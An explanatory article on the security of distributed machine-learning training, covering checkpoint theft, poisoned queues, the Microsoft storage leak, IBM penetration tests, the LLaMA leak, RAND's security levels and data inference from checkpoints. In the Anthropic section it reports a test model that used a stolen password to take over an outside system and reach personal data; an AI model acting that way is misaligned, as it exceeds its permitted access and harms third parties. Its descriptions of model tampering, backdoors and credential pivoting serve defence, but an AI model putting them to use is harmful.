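# Leaked checkpoints and poisoned work queues in distributed machine-learning training

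## What a training cluster saves and what it queues

Distributed training splits the training of one machine-learning model across many processors, often thousands of graphics chips (GPUs) in one data centre. The model consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. At each step, the model processes a batch of examples, and the software measures the error in its outputs. The software then computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to change each weight to reduce that error. A large run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times over weeks or months.

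Checkpoints and work queues keep a distributed training run going. A checkpoint is a set of files that holds the state of the run at one step, so that training can resume after a crash. A work queue is a list from which the machines take their next item, which may be a program to run, a message to act on or a batch of examples to train on. Anyone who obtains a checkpoint has the weights and can run or alter the model. Anyone who can change a checkpoint or add items to a queue can influence the finished model, because the machines resume from the files they find and process the items they receive.

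### One run, from submission to restart

This section uses the training of Apertus as its example. Apertus is a language model with 70 billion parameters (weights) that Swiss public institutions trained in 2025 on Alps, a supercomputer they share with climate modellers and other scientists. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly three months of production work on up to 4,096 GPUs.

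Researchers submitted a launch script to Slurm, a scheduler that keeps jobs in a list and starts each one when enough machines are free. The job ran inside a container image, a software bundle of about 20 GB that the machines load before work begins. Users on Alps supply their own images. Slurm then started the workers, processes that each do part of the run, and each worker got a number called its rank.

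The team had already converted its text into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or parts of words. It stored them in about 2,800 large files, called shards, totaling 63 TB. Small index files record where each document begins and ends. Many workers read the shards at once.

In the simplest arrangement, called data parallelism, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes a different batch. The copies would drift apart if each followed its own gradient, so the GPUs first combine their gradients in an operation called AllReduce. *Checkmate*, by Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, describes AllReduce in two stages. First, the machines split their gradients into chunks and exchange them until each machine holds one chunk that combines the gradients from all of them. Then they pass the combined chunks around until every machine has the full set. The optimizer, the rule that turns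 gradients into weight changes, then applies the same update to every copy. A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, so real runs also split the model itself across GPUs, but they still combine gradients this way.

Because every machine waits for the others, one broken component can stall the whole cluster. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs hardware benchmarks, cites 419 failures in 54 days when Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,000 accelerators, or about one every three hours. Training runs therefore save checkpoints regularly. The Apertus team saved one every 250 steps, and the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), attributes that interval to the Young/Daly formula. In its simplest form, the formula is T = √(2CM), where T is the interval that wastes the least computing, C is the time a save takes, and M is the average time between failures. For Apertus, C was a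 few seconds and M a few hours. If C is 5 seconds and M is 3 hours, for example, T is about 330 seconds.

Restarting a run takes hardly any human attention. After passing a basic start-up check, each Apertus job added its own successor to the Slurm queue. Shortly before a job's time ran out, Slurm signaled it to write a last checkpoint. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open language models with up to 375 billion parameters, describes a tool that relaunches a failed run from the most recent valid checkpoint. It also describes a monitor that checks the training loss (the measured error) every half hour and rewinds the run if the loss jumps. The largest model's run once resumed from the same checkpoint more than forty times before rewinding further got it past the problem. The developers deliberately allowed these repeated restarts so that they would alert an engineer.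 Because the monitor checks only the loss, it would presumably miss a tampered checkpoint that didn't change the loss.

### What a checkpoint contains

Wan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ByteCheckpoint*, describe the checkpointing system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Their inventory of what a run has to save is fairly standard:

- The weights, often at two precisions: a 16-bit version for most of the computation and a 32-bit copy in which very small updates don't get lost to rounding.
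- The optimizer state. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to size the next change.
- The step number and the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate scales every update, and the schedule raises or lowers it as the run goes on.
- The random-number state, so that a resumed run makes the same "random" choices as an uninterrupted one. Each worker has its own. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models for robots and other physical machines, a resumed worker looks up the entry for its own rank and carries on with its current state if it finds none.
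- The position in the data, so that the run neither repeats nor skips examples. ByteDance's data loader also has a buffer of examples that it has read but not yet packed into a batch, so this part of a checkpoint may contain a little actual training text.

A training run can continue without its saved optimizer state. The K2-Horizon developers discarded it partway through training their largest model and continued from the weights alone, raising the learning rate gradually over 1,000 steps. Someone who stole only the weights could continue training the same way.

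Usually no single machine holds the whole state, so each worker writes its own shard. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, the manual page for one training library, describes the resulting folder. Each saved step has its own directory, which contains model shards, optimizer shards and small per-worker files for random numbers and data position. A link named LATEST, stored beside these directories, points to the newest complete checkpoint. If someone reruns the training script, it restores the latest checkpoint automatically. The library marks a directory as "in progress" until every part is on disk and ignores marked directories when it resumes. This guards against half-finished saves but doesn't verify who wrote the files. By default, the weights are stored in safetensors, a format that holds only arrays of numbers and their descriptions. Some of the smaller files come from a PyTorch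 routine built on pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which can run code when a program loads the file.

Sharding a checkpoint does little to protect it from theft. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), training systems typically also store the weights as one consolidated file so that people can run the model at any time, and NVIDIA's library leaves a script that joins the safetensors shards in the same place as the shards.

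Software copies the training state from GPU memory to the machine's ordinary memory, then writes it to storage in the background while the GPUs go back to work. *DataStates-LLM* (2026) describes a system that lets the next training step begin even before the first copy is complete. *Cosmos 3* reports that background writing saves 4% of total training time for the smaller of two models and 9% for the larger, compared with making the GPUs wait for a save every 30 minutes. Red Hat's *Configuring model checkpointing for distributed training with Kubeflow Trainer V2* describes a setup in which each machine writes to its local disk, a background thread uploads the files to object storage (a "bucket" in a service such as Amazon S3), and a resumed job downloads them again. For these transfers, the software gives the training processes the storage credentials as environment variables, which any code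 in those processes can read.

A checkpoint in this sense contains what a programmer chose to save. A process image is a copy of a running program's entire memory, which a tool such as CRIU on Linux takes so that the program can later resume where it left off. An image of a training worker, if it covered GPU memory too, would hold that worker's share of the weights, the batch in progress, any decryption keys in memory and, in Red Hat's set-up, the storage credentials. Leaking it would therefore be worse than leaking an ordinary checkpoint. It is also less useful to keep, because it fits only the program and the arrangement of machines it came from, whereas ByteDance's system can load a checkpoint from eight workers into six.

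### The size of what there is to guard

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits, or 2 bytes, each. Estimates of the full state depend on what the writer counts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts a 32-bit copy of the weights and Adam's two averages, at 4 bytes each, for a total of 840 GB. Cardente, in *Storage Requirements for AI*, allows 2 bytes for the 16-bit weights and 12 for the optimizer and other state, for a total of 980 GB. MLCommons uses 912 GB in its benchmark. The full state is roughly 1 TB, and the 16-bit weights are about a seventh of that.

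A link of 1 Gbit/s carries at most 0.125 GB per second, which gives these minimum copying times:

| What someone copies | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights only | 140 GB | about 19 minutes |
| 32-bit weights and Adam's averages | 840 GB | about 1 hour 52 minutes |
| 16-bit weights and 12 bytes per parameter of other state | 980 GB | about 2 hours 11 minutes |
| 90 checkpoints of 980 GB | 88 TB | about 8 days |

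The last row is there because runs keep more than one checkpoint. The K2-Horizon team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps and deleted older ones, but usually kept one for every 5,000 steps. A scheduled job copied finished checkpoints to Amazon S3. Over the largest model's 450,000 steps, that schedule leaves about 90 checkpoints. A 70-billion-parameter run that kept as many would accumulate 88 TB if each checkpoint included the full state, and twice that with a second copy of each in S3. The defender would then have 180 complete sets of weights to protect. A thief needs only one set, without the optimizer state, although the late ones are worth the most.

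Default settings increase the number of checkpoints kept. NVIDIA's library keeps every checkpoint unless the user sets a limit. Red Hat's software limits only how many checkpoints stay on the local disk. Uploaded checkpoints stay in the storage bucket until the user deletes them or sets a rule to delete them automatically.

A company also can't restrict checkpoint storage to the training run, because other jobs need the checkpoints. Wan and colleagues counted 34,794 cases over six months on ByteDance's platform in which a job had to rearrange a checkpoint for a different set of machines. Only 1,870 were restarts of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data. Another 13,080 came from moving a model to its next stage, and 19,844 came from evaluations. Old checkpoints can also become part of a later model. The largest K2-Horizon model entered its next training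 stage as the average of four checkpoints saved 1,500 steps apart, so tampering with any one of them would have had a diluted effect on the model.

### Three kinds of queue and five ways to poison them

The Slurm list on Alps is a job queue, a service that accepts programs and runs them on the cluster. A message queue carries tasks, results and commands between processes that are already running. A data queue is the stream of examples or batches the model learns from.

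The data a cluster saves and the messages it queues overlap in practice, most of all in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) describes one group of machines generating rollouts (the model's answers or sequences of actions) while another group trains on them. Running the two groups in parallel made the whole process about twice as fast as having them take turns. The rollouts have to pass from one group to the other through some channel, so they are both messages and training data.

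A poisoned queue is one in which an attacker has added, changed, reordered, dropped or replayed items. An added job runs the attacker's program on the cluster, an added message can give a worker an order, and added examples teach the model something its developers did not choose. Changing an item, for instance by putting a different score on a rollout, leaves the number of items the same. Reordering leaves each item intact but can still change the model's weights, because the model learns from the items in sequence. Dropping items can deprive the model of examples on a topic or keep a stop command from arriving. Replaying sends a genuine item again, so that the model trains twice on one batch or a worker repeats an old command.

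Engineers already deal with accidental versions of several of these. On Alps, a Slurm setting lets only one instance of a given training job run at a time, because a failed job that returns to the queue could otherwise overlap with another instance. The Checkmate system keeps a backup of the model up to date by copying gradients off the network. Each gradient must reach the backup exactly once, because a lost or duplicated one spoils the checkpoint. These safeguards address faults, however, whereas an attacker can try again with a more convincing forgery.

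### Who might attack, and with what access

An outsider has no account and depends on something the operators left open, such as a public storage bucket or a queue service that anyone on the internet can reach. Someone with a stolen credential looks to the system like the credential's owner and has the same permissions. An insider, such as an employee or contractor, has their own permissions and probably knows which checkpoint matters. An untrusted worker is a machine in the run that someone else controls. It has to receive weights and data, or at least its share of them, to do its job, and its controller can send back anything.

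Shared hardware gives more people some access. Other workloads ran on the same fleet as K2-Horizon, and ByteDance's platform takes training jobs from internal users and cloud customers. What any of these people could do depends on what they can read and what they can write. The table is based on how the systems work, not on recorded incidents. A backdoor, in the right-hand column, is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

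| | Reading allows an attacker to | Writing allows an attacker to |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | run or alter a copy of the model, and perhaps learn about its training data | choose what the run resumes from, plant a backdoor or, with pickle files, run code |
| Job queue | see programs and settings, sometimes with passwords in them | run programs on the cluster |
| Message queue | follow tasks, results and commands | send false results or commands |
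| Data queue | copy training data | steer what the model learns, including a backdoor |

Network traffic can be used to reconstruct checkpoints. Bhardwaj and colleagues had switches on a 16-machine test cluster copy the gradients to a few ordinary servers, which applied the same updates to their own copy of the model and so had a fresh checkpoint after every step. They built this as a backup, but it suggests that someone with one complete old checkpoint, the optimizer's settings and a full view of the gradients could keep an up-to-date copy of the model without reading the run's storage again.

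Cryptography helps with part of this. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing even one bit of the file gives a different fingerprint. Comparing the file's hash with a stored one exposes tampering unless the attacker can replace the stored hash too. With a digital signature, the holder of a secret key signs the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer approved exactly these bytes. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it, which protects a stolen copy unless the attacker has also stolen the key. A signature remains valid after newer checkpoints are saved, so an attacker can replace the newest checkpoint with an older signed one. In this rollback attack, the signature check passes and the run loses the training done between the two checkpoints.

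## The Microsoft storage leak and the theft of model weights

Cloud storage services also use signatures, to show that whoever holds a link has permission to open the files behind it. In June 2023, a signed link on a public web page gave access to an entire Microsoft storage account containing about 38 TB of private files. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, published that September by the cloud-security company Wiz, is the most detailed report on the leak. Wiz's researchers found the link while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage.

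The page belonged to robust-models-transfer, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub where Microsoft's AI researchers offered image-recognition models to the public. The instructions included a link for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The same storage account also held private material, including backups of two employees' computers. In the backups, Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

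For scale, 38 TB would hold about 270 copies of the 16-bit weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. Copying all 38 TB over a 1 Gbit/s connection would take about three and a half days, and the link had been online for more than 20 months.

### How one link opened the whole account

Azure calls such a link a shared access signature, or SAS token. Its creator chooses how much storage it covers (a single file, a container of files or the whole account), what the holder may do there, and when it expires. The creator's browser fetches the account key, a secret that controls the entire account, and uses it to sign those choices. The choices and the signature go into the web address. When someone opens the address, Azure checks the signature with its own copy of the key and allows whatever the link permits. Editing the address to claim more rights would invalidate the signature. But Azure doesn't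 check the visitor's identity, so a copied link works as well for a stranger as for the intended recipient.

Microsoft's link covered the whole storage account, was valid until October 2051 and granted "full control", which includes overwriting and deleting files. Downloading a model requires only read access. Neither company has explained why the link allowed more than that, but the most likely reason is that its creator chose the permissions carelessly. In its post about the leak, Microsoft (2023) said that a researcher had shared the token inadvertently and that Azure Storage had no vulnerability.

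The leak was more serious than a loss of privacy because it included write access. A stranger could have replaced the public models with altered ones, and people who trusted Microsoft's page would have downloaded them. Wiz pointed out that because the models were pickle files, a replaced file could have run code on users' machines.

### Why the link stayed open

An administrator who checked the account's settings would have seen a private account. The creator's browser signs each link, so Azure has no record of the links and can't list them for administrators. Azure can log requests made through them, but the owner has to turn on detailed logging for each account and pay for it. Even then, a link that nobody uses never appears in the logs.

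Cancelling a link of this type is also awkward, because the owner has to replace the account key, which disables every other link signed with that key. Microsoft mentions a narrower method that cancels access to one container without replacing the key, but it depends on a policy stored on Azure's servers and doesn't work for account-wide links like this one.

The researchers first put a link on GitHub in July 2020. It was due to expire on 5 October 2021, which might have solved the problem, but on 6 October someone replaced it with one that would last thirty years. Microsoft rescans its public GitHub projects for exposed credentials, and the scan found this link, but the finding was marked as a false positive. Microsoft says it has since fixed the cause. Wiz reported the link on 22 June 2023, and Microsoft disabled it within two days.

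Microsoft has made the same mistake elsewhere. Trend Micro describes a Microsoft token that gave write and delete rights over storage used to distribute software. Trend Micro's researchers say they made no unauthorised changes to data that wasn't theirs.

### What Microsoft said, and what nobody knows

Microsoft said the exposed information consisted of backups of two former employees' workstation profiles and their Teams messages with colleagues. It said the leak exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Its post doesn't mention the passwords and keys that Wiz reported. Both accounts could be accurate if the passwords no longer worked, which is plausible for people who had left, but Microsoft didn't say so.

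Wiz's researchers are the only people known to have used the link to look through the private files. Neither company reports that anyone else took those files or that anyone changed a model. Detailed logs would make that more reassuring, but Microsoft doesn't say in its post whether it had any. By default, Azure keeps summary figures on an account's traffic for up to 93 days, about a seventh of the time this link was online, so a theft in 2021 might have left no trace that investigators could find in 2023. Tampering would be easier to rule out, because Microsoft could compare the public models with its original copies, but neither company mentions such a check.

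The exposure actually happened, while theft and tampering remain possibilities. Neither company lists unreleased weights among the exposed files. But if the researchers had kept training checkpoints in that account, anyone with the link could have copied or overwritten them too.

### What stolen credentials reached in IBM's tests

Attackers who find no open link can try to steal a password or an access key, and companies hire testers to find out what an attacker could do with one. *Becoming the trainer* (Hawkins, 2025) describes seven attack scenarios that Hawkins and his colleagues at IBM's X-Force Red have carried out for clients. They targeted Azure ML and Amazon SageMaker, two cloud services for training and running models, and MLflow, a program that records training runs and stores the resulting models. The table groups the results by the credential the testers started with.

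| Stolen credential | What the testers reached |
|---|---|
| A data scientist's Azure ML login | A notebook (a document of runnable code) with an MLflow password in plain text, and through it the models stored in MLflow |
| A token for the company's code repository | The training code. After the testers altered it, a SageMaker machine ran their commands and gave them control |
| Amazon keys with full rights over SageMaker | Administrator control of the machine behind a notebook |
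| Amazon keys with read-only rights | All the files of a stored model |
| Amazon keys that could write to storage but only read SageMaker | A stored model, which the testers replaced with one that ran their code once deployed |
| An Azure access token obtained by phishing | Stored models in Azure ML, which the testers could download and replace with the same result |

Read-only keys were enough to steal model weights. Companies often share such keys more freely than others, reasonably assuming that the holder can't break anything, but the main danger with model weights is that someone will copy them. The keys used to replace a SageMaker model gave no right to change anything in SageMaker itself, only in the storage underneath it, and the service later loaded whatever file it found there. Loose controls on storage therefore leave a company's models open to change even if it guards its training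 platform carefully.

The testers reached a training job through the code repository, without touching the job queue. Machine-learning teams commonly set up their training systems to fetch the latest code and run it, so when the testers changed the code, a legitimate job ran a program that the job's owner hadn't written. Environment variables on the machine they took over were a likely place to find more passwords. Hawkins says these variables frequently hold the credentials for other parts of the training system, such as an MLflow server or a company's main data store. Red Hat's checkpointing software also puts its storage credentials in environment variables.

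These results come from tests, and Hawkins doesn't say how many clients he tested or how often an attack failed. Every scenario starts after the testers have a working credential, so the results show what can happen after a credential is stolen, not how likely the theft is. The models were mostly finished and stored in a registry, a catalogue of models ready for use. A checkpoint from an unfinished run would be just as exposed if the same credential could open the storage it was in. This is probably the case on many clusters, since evaluation jobs have to read the checkpoints.

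That ordinary traffic also makes theft harder to spot. Hawkins describes a search of Amazon's logs that flags any account that lists models, looks up their details and downloads files within 24 hours. An evaluation job might do much the same. Evaluation jobs on ByteDance's platform had to rearrange roughly 109 checkpoints a day, so anyone using such a search would need to know which accounts normally do this work.

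### The LLaMA leak

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA models required no stolen credential. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, in February of that year. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applicants case by case for noncommercial use. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the weights over a file-sharing network.

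The four models have about 118 billion parameters in total, so their 16-bit weights take up about 236 GB, which a 1 Gbit/s connection can transfer in just over half an hour. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not recall those people had already downloaded. Hobbyists were soon running the smaller models on laptops.

This theft did happen, but not in the way the Microsoft leak did. Microsoft accidentally exposed private files to strangers, and nobody is known to have misused them. Meta deliberately gave its weights to people it had approved, and at least one person with access passed them on. A better-configured storage account wouldn't have stopped that person, and a log would have shown only an authorised download. Encryption wouldn't have helped much either, because an approved researcher needs the key to use the model.

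Giving fewer people a copy would have helped, as would letting researchers send questions to a model that stayed on Meta's machines. Either would have reduced some of the benefit Meta wanted from the release, since outside researchers can do far more with the weights than with a chat window. Meta soon chose wider access instead, and in July 2023 it offered the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for most commercial uses too. A company that intends to keep its weights secret faces the same tradeoff between access and security with its own staff, who also need the weights to do their work.

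### RAND's five security levels

How much protection model weights need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the US research institute RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack a company's weights. It also sets out an influential scale of five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

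| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rough upper limit on their effort |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal hacking groups, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
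| SL5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The Microsoft account would have failed at SL1, because an intruder needed only to notice that a public link gave access to more than it should. The IBM tests are harder to place, because an amateur could find a key in a public code repository, but tricking an employee and then working through a company's internal network takes a professional. The person who leaked LLaMA resembles the insiders of SL3, except that Meta had approved access for many outsiders, whom it couldn't supervise as it would employees.

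RAND's researchers advised companies to gather all copies of their weights on a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access to them. They judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from national-security agencies to reach it. *A Playbook for Securing AI Model Weights*, a shorter RAND brief from later in 2024, uses the same five levels.

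The scale measures protection against theft but doesn't directly measure protection against tampering, and a company could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a system that monitors for large outgoing transfers might detect someone copying 140 GB of weights but miss someone overwriting a single shard.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

Until 2026 there was little public evidence of what a leading developer would give up to protect its weights. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed an S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the public. It told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new base model "for more than a month" to strengthen protection against the theft of its weights. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the passage, which comes from the risk factors. In the same section, Anthropic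 warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

The filing describes a postponed start, though several outlets called it a pause, as in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Security work is better done before training starts, because moving a half-trained model to a safer cluster would mean stopping the run and securing every checkpoint already saved.

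CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic named nation-states, state-sponsored groups and its own insiders to investors as threats to its models and data. The company also warned that someone might get a job there under a false identity, or that outsiders might pressure an employee into sharing secrets. On RAND's scale, these attackers belong to SL3 and above. A state that places or recruits an employee combines an insider's access with a government's resources, and the employee's credentials would look normal in the logs.

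Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later its chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, told the wider public that pre-training would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes his reasons, which were to "improve the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend. This is probably the delay that Anthropic had already disclosed in the filing, and Tech Trenches treats it as the same one. However, the passage in the filing concerns theft, while Amodei also cited alignment, so it isn't clear how much of the delay was needed for the security work.

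Amodei said that no security incident, or credible worry that one had occurred, lay behind the decision. The delay is therefore evidence of how seriously Anthropic takes weight theft, and not of an attempted one. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, sets out what the company had done:

- It set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and it plans to move more of its research into similar environments.
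- It found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
- It began replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, which Claude is helping to write.

The restricted clusters are close to RAND's advice to keep weights in a few monitored systems. They cover running the models as well as training them, which matters because a served model needs a copy of its weights on every group of machines that answers requests. The 18,000 issues are harder to judge because the total doesn't show how many would have let someone reach the weights. Amodei said the number was typical of what companies across the industry were finding with AI tools. Attackers can use such tools too, so RAND's 2024 estimates of what attackers can do with a given budget may already be too low.

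Anthropic's filing describes a model that used a stolen credential without being told to. During a cybersecurity test with a partner company, an error left the test environment connected to the internet. NDTV reports that an early version of a model, stuck on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to get administrator access to another organisation's system. It then obtained more credentials, changed settings and reached one person's personal data. IBM's testers had moved from one stored password to the next in much the same way. There are no reports that the model reached any weights, but it did enter a real system outside the test.

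A six-week delay matters to a leading developer. According to Mathur, Amodei pointed out that only a few months often separate the leading US companies, and that the gap between US and Chinese models is generally six to twelve months. A rival who stole the newest weights could close such a gap in the time it takes to copy them, which makes a six-week delay easier to justify.

Readers outside the company disagree about how much it matters. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic knows the original start date and only Anthropic will decide when the security work is good enough, so nobody else can check either. The same writer still believes Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, made nearly the opposite complaint about the filing, that the company was playing down its willingness to make real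 sacrifices for safety. Tech Trenches' objection seems right, and it applies even more to the security work than to the dates. An outsider can't tell from Anthropic's general description of the new clusters which of RAND's attackers they would stop.

Amodei said Anthropic could delay its latest frontier model further "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

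## What a leaked checkpoint reveals about the training data

A stolen checkpoint can also expose the model's training data, which may include private messages, medical records or text that the developer promised to keep confidential. The checkpoint files may contain some of the training examples in readable form. An attacker has to infer the rest from the weights and the optimizer state, which is easier with more than one checkpoint. Researchers have demonstrated several of these inferences in experiments, mostly on small models. There seems to be no public report of a thief using them on a stolen checkpoint.

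### Examples and credentials saved in plain form

The easiest data to recover is whatever the data loader had waiting when the run saved its state. A simple loader saves only its position, such as a shard's name and an offset within it, and a resumed run reads the examples from the dataset again. ByteDance's loader also saves its buffer of waiting examples. Even if they are stored as tokens, anyone with the model's tokenizer (the table that matches integers to words and parts of words) can turn them back into text, and developers commonly keep the tokenizer beside the weights.

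Each buffer is tiny compared with the dataset, but the documents add up over many processes and saves. If 500 loading processes each had 100 documents waiting, one checkpoint would contain 50,000 documents, and the 90 checkpoints that K2-Horizon's schedule leaves would contain up to 4.5 million. The checkpoints from a given run may contain none. The run's developers can check whether the loader's documentation lists buffered examples as part of the saved state, or look inside one of the checkpoint files.

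A thief could also learn where the data came from by reading file paths. A saved position has to identify a shard, and if it uses the full path, that path may include a folder named after a hospital or a publisher.

A process image, which is a copy of a running program's memory, would be worse because it holds the current batch and any that the loader has fetched ahead of time. If it also holds credentials for the dataset's storage, the thief can download all of the data, and the decryption key may be in the same image. Many systems save such an image automatically when a program crashes, to help engineers find the fault. These risks are inferred from what a program keeps in memory, and none of the incidents or tests described so far includes an example.

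### What a single checkpoint reveals

Without raw examples, an attacker can try membership inference, which means judging whether a given example was in the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have trained on, so the usual method is to run the example through the model, measure the loss and guess that the example was in the data if the loss is low enough. A correct guess can be harmful by itself. For instance, learning that someone's record was in the data from a clinical trial may reveal their diagnosis.

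Simple versions of this attack barely work when the attacker has only one model to examine. In *How to Combine Membership-Inference Attacks on Multiple Updated Models* (2022), Jagielski, Wu and colleagues tried two of them on models trained on images, shopping records and film reviews. The attacks were right between 45% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Rebuilding a training example is harder than recognising one, but some attacks can do it for small image classifiers. Under certain conditions, the final weights of such a network are close to a weighted combination of contributions from individual training examples, and an attacker can try to solve for those examples. Habani and Refael (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, found that the quality of the reconstructions depends on the optimizer. On two standard small-image datasets, models trained with Muon, a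 newer optimizer, sometimes gave clearer reconstructions than models trained with plain gradient descent, depending on the network and the training. Models trained with Adam resisted the attacks more consistently.

These attacks adjust a trial image in tiny steps until it fits the weights. That approach fails for text because a word can't change by a tiny amount, as Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*. Someone with a stolen language model would more likely prompt it and look for memorised passages in its output.

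### Comparing two checkpoints

A second checkpoint helps because the two models differ only through the training between them. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, turned this into a way of searching for the new text. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word. For any phrase, they took the probability that the newer model gave to each word, subtracted the probability from the older model, and added up the differences:

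differential score = Σ [P_new(word i | earlier words) − P_old(word i | earlier words)]

If the older model gives each word of a five-word phrase a probability of 0.01 and the newer one gives 0.80, the score is 5 × 0.79 = 3.95, out of a maximum of 5. A high score suggests that the phrase, or something like it, was in the new data.

The attacker can build the phrase one word at a time without guessing it first. They start with single words, keep those with the highest scores, try every possible next word after each, and keep the best results again, repeating until the phrases are long enough.

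The researchers tested the method by training one model on a dataset and a second on the same dataset plus several copies of an invented phrase, called a canary, such as "NASA used deadly carbon devices". Five copies of a canary make up about one word in a million in a set of Reddit comments with 20 million words. With five copies, a canary made of rare words scored 2.83 on a small recurrent network and 3.22 on a transformer, the design behind current language models. A canary made of both rare and common words scored only 0.23 and 0.39 with five copies, but 3.04 and 3.25 with fifty.

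They then retrained the model with messages from online discussion groups in place of canaries. With hockey messages, the search found phrases such as "Minnesota North Stars playoff". With messages about Middle Eastern politics, it found the sentence "Turkey searched an American plane", which occurred six times in the messages and never in the Reddit comments. Given only the first word, the two-model search ranked that sentence second. A search with the newer model alone didn't rank it in the top 10,000, and needed the first three words to rank it in the top 100. Other high-scoring phrases, such as "Arab governments invaded Turkey", don't appear in the messages. An attacker could therefore learn the topic of the new text with some confidence but couldn't be sure that a particular phrase appeared in it.

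The checkpoints of a training run are closer together than most of these pairs. A run continues from existing weights and sees mostly new data, whereas many of the experiments retrained a model from scratch on the old and new data together. Canary scores were higher when training continued from the old weights than when the model was retrained (3.56 against 3.03 in one comparison). But a canary's score fell from 3.27 to 0.26 when training then continued on other text. The most revealing pair is therefore the last checkpoint before the private text and the first one after it. A run that keeps a checkpoint every 250 steps gives a thief a much closer pair than one that keeps one every 5,000.

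A phrase that appears once among billions in a large pre-training run would probably leave a much fainter trace than these canaries did. Data used for fine-tuning, in which a finished model trains further on a small specialised dataset, is more exposed because the model usually sees each example several times. The model from before fine-tuning is also often public, so a thief needs to steal only the fine-tuned checkpoint.

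Old checkpoints can also expose personal data that someone has asked a company to delete. If the company retrains its model without that person's messages but keeps the old version in storage, anyone who has both versions can compare them to look for text from the messages, which are the only difference in the training data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that a service can reduce this leak by returning only its model's few most likely next words. That doesn't help against someone who has the weights and can compute every probability.

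### Who was in the data, and when

Membership inference also improves with a second checkpoint, for much the same reason that two averages can reveal a value that neither reveals alone. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of its 99 employees, $50,000, then hires one more person and publishes the new average, $50,500. The new employee's salary is 100 × $50,500 − 99 × $50,000, or $100,000.

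Neural networks are more complicated, so Jagielski and colleagues used the model's loss on a given example. They calculated the loss before and after an update, then took the difference or the ratio. An unusually large improvement suggested that the example was in the update. On a simple classifier of clothing images, the best attack using only the updated model was right 52% of the time. Comparing the updated model with the earlier version raised the accuracy to 79% when the update contained ten images. With 320 new images, the accuracy was 70%, because each image had less influence.

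An attacker with a series of checkpoints can also estimate when an example entered the training data. In a test with eight successive updates to an image classifier, the attacker had to decide whether an image was in any of them and, if so, which one. The attack got both answers right 38.1% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing. The date can be sensitive. If a hospital adds each patient's record at diagnosis, for example, the date shows roughly when that patient became ill.

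The attack was most reliable when the new data differed sharply from the old. In one test, the first dataset showed aeroplanes and cats, and the update showed cars and birds. The attack identified only about a fifth of the new training images, but up to 98% of its picks were correct. A general language model later trained on medical notes undergoes a similar change, though these results come from small classifiers and may not carry over. Some of the attacks also required a batch of examples that included many actual training examples, which few attackers would have in practice.

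### Finding a substitute for the data

A thief who wants to train another model may not need the original examples if other text would have the same effect. Morris and colleagues looked for such text using a public base model and a fine-tuned version of it. They computed a gradient for each of thousands of public documents, then selected a set whose combined effect would move the base model's weights towards the fine-tuned model's. They tested the set by training a fresh copy of the base model on it.

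| Classification task | Accuracy with randomly chosen text | Accuracy with selected text | Accuracy with the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, 4 topics | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 categories | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

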